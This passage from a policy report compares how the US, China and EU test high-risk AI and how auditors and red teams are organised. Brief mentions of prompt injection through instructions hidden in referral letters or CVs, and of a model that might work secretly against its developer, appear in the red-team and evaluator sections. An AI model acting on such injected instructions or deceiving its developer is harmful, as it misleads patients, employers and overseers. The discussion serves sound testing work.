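| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot products |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop |

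The rule had some effect, since agencies withdrew several tools and Veterans Affairs documented its practices for dozens of medical and other uses. But the inventories are the agencies' own accounts, and a completed entry is evidence that someone recorded a test, not that the test was good. Agencies may also have run tests they didn't record, though MeriTalk reported before the deadline that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

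Reclassifying a tool as not high-impact takes less work than testing it, because the agency then doesn't have to follow any of the seven practices. That may explain why waivers are rare. The only one FedScoop described was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Some reclassifications are probably right, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone. Other agencies may be overlooking high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration reported none, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

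The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department filled in most of the missing information, but that its border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the earlier entries on the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although the department had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also retired a tool, first deployed in 2019, that scored how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's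 minimal transparency standards.

### When AI advice counts as a "principal basis"

AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact did not meet the definition, often because the output was not a principal basis for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argued that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

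The definition matters most in hiring. The federal personnel office (OPM) advises agencies in its memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that AI for screening résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on it. OPM takes a similar view of AI that scores or ranks candidates, whereas the European Commission's guidelines class such ranking tools as high-risk.

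OPM adds that if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the application, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. The distinction is sensible, but an agency can't tell which case applies without studying how its officials behave. The University of Washington hiring experiment showed that people may follow a biased AI even when the choice is theirs. An agency that assumes its officials judge independently will class the tool as not high-impact, and so will have no duty under M-25-21 to run the test that could show this assumption is wrong.

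Federal personnel rules still require selection methods to be job-related, and OPM wants agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening on samples, though it sets no sample size or error rate. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still not be subject to the minimum practices.

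### Federal tests of frontier models

Federal policy treats frontier models, the most capable general models, separately. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing whether these models can carry out cyberattacks, but companies may decline to take part. Proposals to make frontier testing mandatory were still under discussion in early December. A law requiring these tests would not supply tests for hiring or triage tools, because it would concern the dangerous abilities of a general model rather than the errors of a product built on it. Many high-risk systems do not use a frontier model.

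### China's question banks and pass marks

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for some public services. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set the standard for that assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, according to SESEC. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 and keeps most of the numbers in TC260-003. It appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

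The provider writes three banks of questions, draws random samples from them and puts the sampled questions to its model:

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
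| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 2024 document requires two software checks, a keyword search and a classification model. The main question bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and providers can distribute the remaining 870 as they choose. Providers should update the banks at least monthly.

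The provider must also check its training data. People must review a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent of these must be free of the listed risks. The provider must also use software to check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that portion must be free of those risks.

The numbers are not all equally binding. The 2024 document makes the sample sizes and required results mandatory but only recommends the sizes of the question banks. The 2025 standard puts the 90 per cent minimum in its main requirements but moves the question banks, samples and refusal rates to an appendix labelled "for reference".

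### From the test to the filing

Under the 2024 document, a provider may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. For each provision, the assessor records whether the service conforms, does not conform or is not covered, and attaches evidence. A provider that uses a different safeguard can explain why it works equally well. If the provider assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. The provider submits the report when it files the service with the authorities.

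A report can conclude that a service only partially meets the requirements, but the document does not specify whether the authorities may accept that result. The document requires a company that builds on someone else's general model to choose one that has already been filed with the authorities. This partly addresses the problem of shared responsibility, because the authorities receive information about both the underlying model and the service.

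The 2025 standard supports the same filing system. Its published text lists the organisations and people that drafted it, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. CEN and CENELEC do not disclose who drafted the EU's AI standards. CSET, which translated the Chinese standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

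### What fixed numbers achieve

A fixed sample and pass mark give every provider the same minimum workload and prevent providers from lowering the target after a bad result. The samples are also large enough that the test can usually distinguish a model slightly below the pass mark from one slightly above it. On 1,000 questions, a model that answers safely 88 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the 90 per cent mark, while one that answers safely 92 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance.

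The two refusal tests work well together because a provider cannot meet the standard with a chatbot that refuses everything. Such a chatbot would pass the first test but fail the second. A triage tool needs similar limits on both missed emergencies and false alarms.

Users would probably see a smaller share of unsafe answers than the 100 in 1,000 allowed, because the test questions concentrate on risky subjects and the 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before the service filters it. But this score does not measure the finished product.

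### What the Chinese tests miss

The pass mark is the same for all providers, but each writes its own questions and its own rules for recognising an unsafe answer. One provider could ask directly for discriminatory statements, which most models refuse to produce, while another could hide the same request in a story. If both models scored 93 per cent, a buyer could not conclude that they were equally safe.

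The 90 per cent mark is also an average over all 31 risks. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a question bank concern age discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score about 97.5 per cent if it answered everything else safely. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this.

Political rules make the scores harder to interpret outside China. Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". Some, such as promoting terrorism, would count as harmful in most countries, but the list also includes undermining national unity and harming the national image. An accurate answer about a government failure could therefore count as unsafe. A general chatbot also cannot avoid politics altogether, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".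 A high score may partly reflect political conformity, and the overall figure does not show how much.

Neither document contains measures for the four high-risk fields. Both require protection "appropriate to the level of risk" for medical information services, and the 2025 standard extends this to public security, but neither gives a number for missed diagnoses or false matches. The discrimination questions test what a model writes about groups, not whether it selects fewer of their members for interviews. Many hiring tools probably fall outside the rules, which cover services that generate content for the public.

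The rules require little testing of medical accuracy, even for a public health chatbot. The question bank needs only 20 questions on answers that grossly contradict scientific knowledge, and a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. If the chatbot answered all ten correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 26 per cent.

### The two approaches compared

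| Part of a minimum standard | US federal agencies | Chinese public generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | High-impact uses, with tests that each agency designs | Answers, refusals and training data, with questions that each provider writes on set subjects |
| How to score | Each agency chooses | Set percentages, but each provider writes the rules for judging answers |
| What result to require | Each agency decides | 90% safe answers; at least 95% and at most 5% refusals on the two refusal tests |
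| Who checks | A reviewer inside the agency; the budget office can request records | The provider or an assessor it hires; the authorities receive the report |

Suppose an American veterans' hospital and a Chinese health app both use a chatbot to advise people with chest pain. If the hospital classes the chatbot as high-impact, it must test for the outcomes it expects in real use, but it may decide that missing one heart attack in 50 is acceptable. The Chinese provider has to reach 90 per cent on its safety questions, but its chatbot could miss one heart attack in five and still pass, because so few of those questions have to be about medical accuracy.

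## Who runs the tests and who checks them

A Chinese chatbot provider may test its own service, and an American agency may have its own staff review its assessment. In the EU, most providers of hiring, education and policing tools will also check their own systems. Alternatively, a paid auditor, a laboratory approved by an official body, or the government can do the work.

| Who tests | Independence | Access | Cost | Comparability |
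|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | None | Complete | Lowest | Poor, unless a common protocol fixes the test |
| A paid auditor | Weak if the client can replace the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | A fee for each audit | Poor if auditors choose their own methods |
| An accredited laboratory or notified body | Stronger, because it can lose its approval, but the provider still pays | Partly set by law | Higher fees and possible queues | Good only if all laboratories use the same test |
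| A government | Strong, unless it also uses the product | Depends on the law or on volunteers | Taxpayers usually pay | Good if every product faces the same test |

The provider of a hiring tool can rerun its tests every night and trace a bad score to the instruction that caused it, more easily than any outsider could. But the managers who want to release the tool also decide how hard to look for faults. New York's bias audits use an outside auditor, but the employer chooses and pays them. NIST's face recognition tests avoid that problem because a public laboratory runs every product on the same set of photographs, which developers can't see.

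### When EU law requires an outside body

Before release, every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the AI Act's requirements. An outside assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools, exam marking, reoffending scores and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
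| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| The same biometric systems without such standards | A notified body, or a public supervisory authority if the police will use the system |
| AI in products that need outside assessment, including many medical devices | The notified body for the product, which also checks the AI requirements |

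A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documentation against the EU AI Act and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the test results before a hiring tool goes on sale, although an authority can demand the documents later.

A notified body can ask for the training and test data, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. This is a much stronger check, but the body has no pass mark, so two notified bodies could accept different error rates for the same kind of product.

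If no standard for accuracy is ready by December 2027, a company selling remote face recognition will have to use an outside assessor, while a company selling a hiring tool will still assess itself but with less guidance.

Lawmakers limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with AI outside product safety. The Commission can extend it to the other Annex III uses, but must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. They may not have enough even for the current rules. Medical devices are a discouraging precedent. In 2023 the EU had to postpone deadlines for older devices, partly because notified bodies could not assess them all in time.

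### How other fields make laboratories comparable

A water company can send samples to different laboratories and expect similar results, largely because of accreditation. An accreditation body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence in testing. Its assessors examine the laboratory's staff skills, equipment, methods, records and uncertainty calculations. They also watch tests in progress and return regularly.

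Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency rounds, in which an organiser sends the same item to all of them and compares their results. A common score is

*z* = (laboratory's result − reference result) ÷ allowed spread.

Suppose several laboratories test one version of the hiring tool on the same applications. In the reference result, the tool puts forward 90 per cent of qualified applicants, and the organiser allows a spread of 2 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 84 per cent gets a *z* of −3. By the usual convention, a score more than 2 from zero is a warning, and a score 3 or more from zero requires action. The laboratory might find that it had used an old cut-off score or misread the rule for judging who was qualified.

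Laboratories can agree and still be wrong, because they may all use the same faulty judge. An organiser could guard against this by planting known faults, for example by altering a triage tool so that it misses one heart attack in 20. Planted faults would also show how well a red team finds faults.

Accreditation in AI has so far mainly covered audits of how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits, but not for laboratories that test AI products.

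The joint tests by national AI institutes are closer to proficiency rounds. When the institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran the same office tasks, their safety results nearly matched, but one model's share of fully correct and safe runs differed by about 23 percentage points. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. With only two laboratories and no reference result, the exercise could not show which figure was more accurate.

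A single assessor can also apply one process to several companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies, so the results don't cover hiring or triage.

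The EU is also paying for common testing methods, again for general models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that a group including France's national testing laboratory will work on standardising adversarial tests of the models' hacking abilities. A national laboratory could do similar work on hiring tools, but this project does not cover them.

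### The UK's plan for an assurance market

The UK government hoped the market for independent checks would grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems can be trusted. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were lowered. Independent firms made up only a small part of the market.

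The roadmap lists obstacles in quality, skills, access to information and innovation. A hospital that hires an assurance firm to check a triage tool cannot easily judge the quality of the firm's work, and the firm may not get the data it needs from the tool's provider. The department proposed bringing professional and standards bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

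Certifying individual auditors is a sensible start where methods are still changing, but two certified auditors could test the same triage tool differently. Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap but left office in 2026, so its successor is now responsible for carrying it out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

In autumn 2026, two frontier developers began letting assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

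| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
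| Redaction | Set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture from METR, a third-party evaluator. METR may disclose what access it actually had, which matters because Anthropic makes the final decision on redactions.

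OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they break that promise. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen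 the relationships.

An outside reviewer has already disagreed in part with a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made any redactions.

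### What would work for a hiring tool

The right to disclose limits would transfer easily to audits of the hiring tool. The auditor could publish what it asked for, what the provider refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the provider withheld all applications from people over 50, a buyer would know from the report that the audit could not detect age discrimination. A regulator could receive the unredacted report, as OpenAI's board committee does.

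Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This approach also suits high-risk systems, because claims about them are often easier to measure. It is much easier for an auditor to test whether a hiring tool puts forward 90 per cent of qualified warehouse applicants than whether a frontier model would ever work secretly against its developer.

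The same staffing would not be practical for hiring tools. Six people working for four months is two person-years of labour, so giving 200 tools the same attention would take 400 person-years. Even reviewing documents takes time. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received 110 pages of extra material for one review of an Anthropic risk report and asked more than 70 further questions over two months.

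Access to the developer's office is also less useful for assessing a hiring tool, because the best evidence about the tool's errors is in employers' records of applicants, which the developer may not hold. For a triage tool, the best evidence is in hospital records. An assessor who cannot obtain these records will miss that evidence, even with access to every message at the developer.

Deep access does not make test results comparable. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside teams use their own methods. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

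### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who fails a product may lose the client. Personal ties can also weaken independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges (2026) cites this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that it is not. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Commercial interests can overlap too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion.

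Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

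The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about who is qualified for a job. But the experiment is strong evidence that people in the same profession can report more honestly under different rules. Hiring-tool providers could pay into a similar fund.

Anthropic favours a pooled fund or government money in the long run, according to 春夏冬, but for now it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Under both arrangements, the AI company can still revoke the evaluator's access, and preventing that would take a legal right to inspect. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) suggested a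 separate oversight board to set and monitor rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

### Trade secrets

Auditors can run many tests without seeing how a system works. NIST measures face recognition errors this way, and a laboratory could test the hiring tool's scores the same way. Providers who fear that an auditor will leak their methods to another client would not have to reveal those methods for such tests.

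Testers need to see inside the tool to answer some questions. If the tool selects few women, its outputs alone may not show whether the cause is the training data or an instruction about employment gaps. Ee and colleagues recommend secure platforms that let outsiders run detailed tests without taking a copy of the model. Confidentiality contracts and separate teams for competing clients would reduce the remaining risk of leaks. Secrecy can therefore justify redacting a tool's instructions from a public report, but it is a poor reason to redact its error rates.

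Publication can also alert attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for an attack that applicants could copy into their CVs, provided it has a fixed end, but less reasonable for discrimination. Rejected applicants cannot exploit a finding of discrimination, and employers need to know about it so they can stop using the tool.

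### The cost to small providers

A large company can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of customers, but a start-up may have only three. The AI Act requires conformity assessment fees to take account of small providers' needs and to be lower for smaller providers, in proportion to their size. Lower fees do not reduce the cost of the provider's own work, such as preparing documents and correcting faults.

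Providers would save more by sharing a test. Suppose it costs €500,000 to collect 3,000 applications and have recruiters agree on which applicants were qualified. If one laboratory builds the set and 50 providers use it, each provider's share is €10,000. If each provider commissions its own, they spend €25 million in total and get results that nobody can compare. The laboratory would have to replace used applications, which would reduce the saving, but a common test could still cost a small provider less than a private one.

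## How a shared baseline could be set

Fifty providers can share one set of job applications for testing only if they agree on what "qualified" means and how many qualified applicants a tool may miss. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose settling such questions in two layers. A general standard would specify how to test every high-risk system, how to state the uncertainty and which records to keep. A sector profile would add the measures and pass marks for one field of use. For example, a triage profile could use the general calibration test and set how far predicted risks may differ from actual risks in each group of patients.

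### Why pass marks differ by use

Bisconti and Galisai argue for splitting the work because tolerable error depends on the use. They say a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis.

One pair of limits on misses and false alarms could not suit both a tool that detects heart attacks and one that flags rude comments on a website. Suppose tool A misses 1 per cent of the cases it should catch and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, while tool B misses 5 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 cases should be caught, A misses two fewer than B on average and raises about 140 more false alarms. A is therefore the better tool only if a miss does more than about 70 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for heart attacks but not for rude comments.

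This argument justifies different pass marks for different uses, but the EU's draft risk standard also allows them for two providers selling triage tools to the same hospital, which the argument does not justify. The same argument suggests that a profile for "healthcare" would be too broad, because some mistakes that are acceptable in a program that books follow-up appointments would be unacceptable in a triage tool. Each profile should cover one use, even though that means writing more of them.

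The general standard should set some numbers, such as a 95 per cent confidence level, which can apply to both a hiring tool and a triage tool. It should also prevent the provider of either tool from hiding failed attempts.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that, under this split, a sector regulator and a digital regulator may each assume the other is responsible for a check. A profile can prevent this by naming the authority responsible for each requirement.

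### Three ways to set a pass mark

A triage assistant might sort the records of 3,000 patients who turned out to need urgent care and place 66 of them (2.2 per cent) too low in the queue. Whether that error rate is good enough depends on the comparison used in the profile.

The profile sets a ceiling on the failure rate, and the product passes if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound lies below it. The assistant's bound is about 2.7 per cent, so it would pass a ceiling of 3 per cent. Using the bound instead of the observed rate stops a provider from passing with a very small test. Two misses in 100 cases is a lower observed rate, but its upper bound is about 6 per cent, so a product with that result would fail.

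A ceiling on error rates works even where no human does the same job. No police officer could compare 20,000 passers-by with 5,000 photographs, so a face recognition system has no human error rate to match. But a ceiling set without regard to current practice can do harm. If nurses miss 6 per cent of urgent patients, a 3 per cent ceiling would keep out a tool that misses 4 per cent.

**Non-inferiority to current human practice.** The system may be slightly worse than people, but only by less than a stated margin:

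upper bound of (system error − human error) < margin.

Suppose experienced nurses sort the same 3,000 records and miss 60. The assistant alone misses 46 patients, the nurses alone miss 40, and both miss another 20. The difference is 6 in 3,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The 20 shared misses cancel out, so the standard error is

√(46 + 40 − 6² ÷ 3,000) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.31 percentage points,

and the upper bound is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.31 ≈ 0.7 points. The assistant passes if the margin is 1 point and fails if it is 0.5.

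Running a smaller test does not make this rule easier to pass, unlike the "no statistically significant difference" rule for face recognition. With 300 records and the same error rates, the upper bound would be about 1.8 points, so the assistant would fail.

The human benchmark has to be fair, though. Nurses who read records without seeing the patient will probably do worse than they would at work, which would make the assistant look better by comparison. The benchmark must also stay fixed. If each new product only had to come within one percentage point of the last approved one, the error rate could rise by almost 5 points over five generations. Drug researchers call this biocreep, and the remedy is to keep comparing new products with the original human benchmark.

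**Comparison with the best available system.** The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the largest general models, commits signatories to recognising that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A triage profile could likewise require each product to come within a margin of the best one on the common test, so the requirement would rise as the best product improved.

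The best score among competing products is partly luck. If ten tools each have a true miss rate of 2 per cent, the luckiest will typically score about 1.6 per cent on 3,000 cases, and the other nine will look worse although they are equally good. The best product may also be unsafe. Comparison with the leader is therefore more useful for deciding when to tighten a ceiling than for approving products. For triage, a profile could combine a ceiling with a test of non-inferiority to nurses.

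### Who should choose the margin

With a margin of 1 percentage point, a system could miss up to ten more of every 1,000 urgent patients and still pass. Statisticians can calculate how many cases are needed to test that margin, but they have no special authority to decide whether ten is too many. The provider has an interest in a wide margin, and so, to a lesser degree, does a laboratory that depends on providers' fees.

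A public authority should make the choice after hearing from clinicians and patients, and it should publish its reasons. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw similarly want the European Commission to preside over EU standards that attract serious political disagreement, in the form of common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

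Officials may know little about triage, so the technical committee could show them what several possible margins would mean in missed patients, false alarms and testing costs. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes a digital record that gives the justification for each threshold, such as a World Health Organization guideline or a documented consultation. Anyone who disputed a threshold could then see where it came from.

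### An invented example: a triage assistant

The table applies an invented profile to the same invented assistant. "Bound" means the 95 per cent confidence bound on the side less favourable to the product.

| Part | What the profile requires | What the testers find |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests one of five urgency levels for adults arriving at an emergency department; a nurse decides | The sales material describes the same use |
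| Common core tests | The version on sale, hidden cases from six hospitals and five runs per case; same level in all runs for at least 95% of cases (lower bound) | Same level for 97% of 6,000 cases; bound above 96% |
| Urgent patients placed too low | 3,000 urgent cases; bound below 3%, and less than 1 point above nurses | 66 misses; bounds of 2.7% and 0.7 points |
| The same error by group | At least 500 urgent cases in each of four age and sex groups; bound below 5% | Three groups pass; women under 65 have 20 misses in 500, with a bound of 5.8% |
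| Non-urgent patients placed too high | 3,000 non-urgent cases; bound below 20% | 540 errors; bound of 19.2% |
| Red team | 400 hours, four people, six areas, full access to what the provider added | Two serious faults, both repaired and retested |
| User trial | 30 nurses, each with five wrong suggestions planted among 50 simulated patients; at least 75% corrected (lower bound) | 129 of 150 corrected; bound of about 80% |
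| Report | Every result, failed attempt and known gap, on a common form | Complete |
| Decision | Release only if the product meets every requirement | No release |

The first run of each case counts towards accuracy, and the other four measure consistency. The assistant passes every test based on an average but fails the group rule. Without that rule, hospitals would have bought a tool whose miss rate was 4 per cent for younger women and 1.8 per cent for everyone else.

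The provider might respond by excluding women under 65 from the intended use. The profile should not allow that without a clinical reason, because emergency departments would still have to triage those women and would need a separate procedure for them. It would be better to find out why the assistant misses them, fix it and retest it on new cases.

A good product can fail a test of 500 cases. To pass, the assistant can miss at most 16 of the 500 women. If its true miss rate were 3 per cent, comfortably below the limit, it would still fail about a third of the time. The provider could ask for a larger sample, as long as it asks before seeing any results.

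### A red-team minimum without a list of attacks

A standard can set the minimum effort a red team must make and let the team choose its attacks. EU law already does this for security tests at large banks and other important financial firms. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in February 2025 (published on EUR-Lex) requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. The firm chooses at least three attack scenarios, and no more than one may rest on a speculative threat. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. A public authority must approve the plan, but the regulation does not specify which attacks testers must use.

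The bank rules also let the firm give testers a "leg-up", such as information, if they cannot get past one defence and time is running out, so that they can test what lies behind it. A triage red team could get the same help. If a login screen blocks its testers for a week, the provider should let them in and record that it did so.

Twelve weeks would be excessive for many hiring tools. For the triage assistant, the invented minimum is 400 hours over at least four weeks. The team spends at least 40 hours on each of six areas:

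- patients who play down their symptoms;
- missing or contradictory readings;
- languages and dialects that local patients speak;
- different treatment of similar patients;
- instructions hidden in referral letters;
- nurses working under time pressure.

The remaining 160 hours are for whatever looks most promising. The fixed hours prevent a team from spending all its time on the easiest kind of failure, and the free hours let it follow up on a strange result.

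Majumdar and colleagues note that most red-teamers employed by AI companies have limited proficiency in language, society and culture, history, law or ethics. The triage team should include an emergency clinician, a security specialist and someone who knows the patients' languages. Bisconti and Galisai would also require the team to be independent of the developers, which an internal team can be if it reports to different managers.

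**Access.** *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other assessments of frontier models have taken more than 20 working days. The paper describes three levels of access, from sending questions and reading answers to full access to the model's internal workings. A company that builds a triage assistant on someone else's model may not be able to offer the fullest level, but it can still give the red team everything it added itself, including its instructions, scoring rules and logs.

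A red-teaming report should record the team's size, expertise and division of work, which are among the categories that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses to classify earlier exercises. It should also list the hours spent on each area, all successful attacks and anything left untested. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teams often lack explicit accountability, and recommends following security testing, where the team demonstrates a weakness and works with the organisation to fix it. The bank rules are more specific, requiring a cause, a remedy and responsible staff for every finding.

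Hours are a crude measure because a team can spend 400 hours testing poorly, but planted faults would expose poor testing. Rigid rules can also backfire, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that some organisations may reject specifications that are too prescriptive. The bank rules allow a firm to hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances if it takes and records measures to reduce the resulting risks. A triage profile could allow the same exception.

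### When to test again

Bisconti and Galisai want providers to write down, before release, which changes will trigger a new assessment. Otherwise a provider will have to decide whether to delay an improvement it has just paid for, and will be tempted to call the change minor. Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, so the response should depend on what changed. The figures below are invented.

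| Change | Minimum response for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | All benchmark tests and 100 hours of red-teaming; a new user trial if the advice looks different to nurses |
| New instructions or a new cut-off score | All benchmark tests, and red-teaming of the areas most likely to change |
| New training data | All benchmark tests, with a fresh check that no test cases have leaked |
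| A new hospital or a marked change in patients | A local trial in which the assistant runs but nurses do not see its advice |
| A new use, such as triage of children | The full procedure, as for a new product |
| A serious incident or a new kind of attack | A test for that weakness within 30 days |
| No known change | All benchmark tests once a year |

If a provider compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each add 0.2 points to the miss rate will raise it by 2 points without any single comparison causing alarm. Providers should therefore test each version against the original pass marks.

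Monitoring can catch unplanned changes. If the assistant normally misses 22 in 1,000 urgent patients, it would miss 35 or more by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so a hospital that sees that many misses should investigate. A small hospital may take months to see 1,000 urgent patients, so providers should pool results from all their customers while also checking for problems at individual sites.

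### What happened with car crash tests

Critics of common standards argue that firms will soon do no more than the minimum, because they have no reason to do better once they have passed. They also argue that developers will build products for the test instead of for real use. Car crash tests provide evidence on both points.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. When it introduced a side-impact test in 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating. By 2021 almost all did, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). In a study of ten years of real crashes, drivers of cars with good side ratings were 70 per cent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

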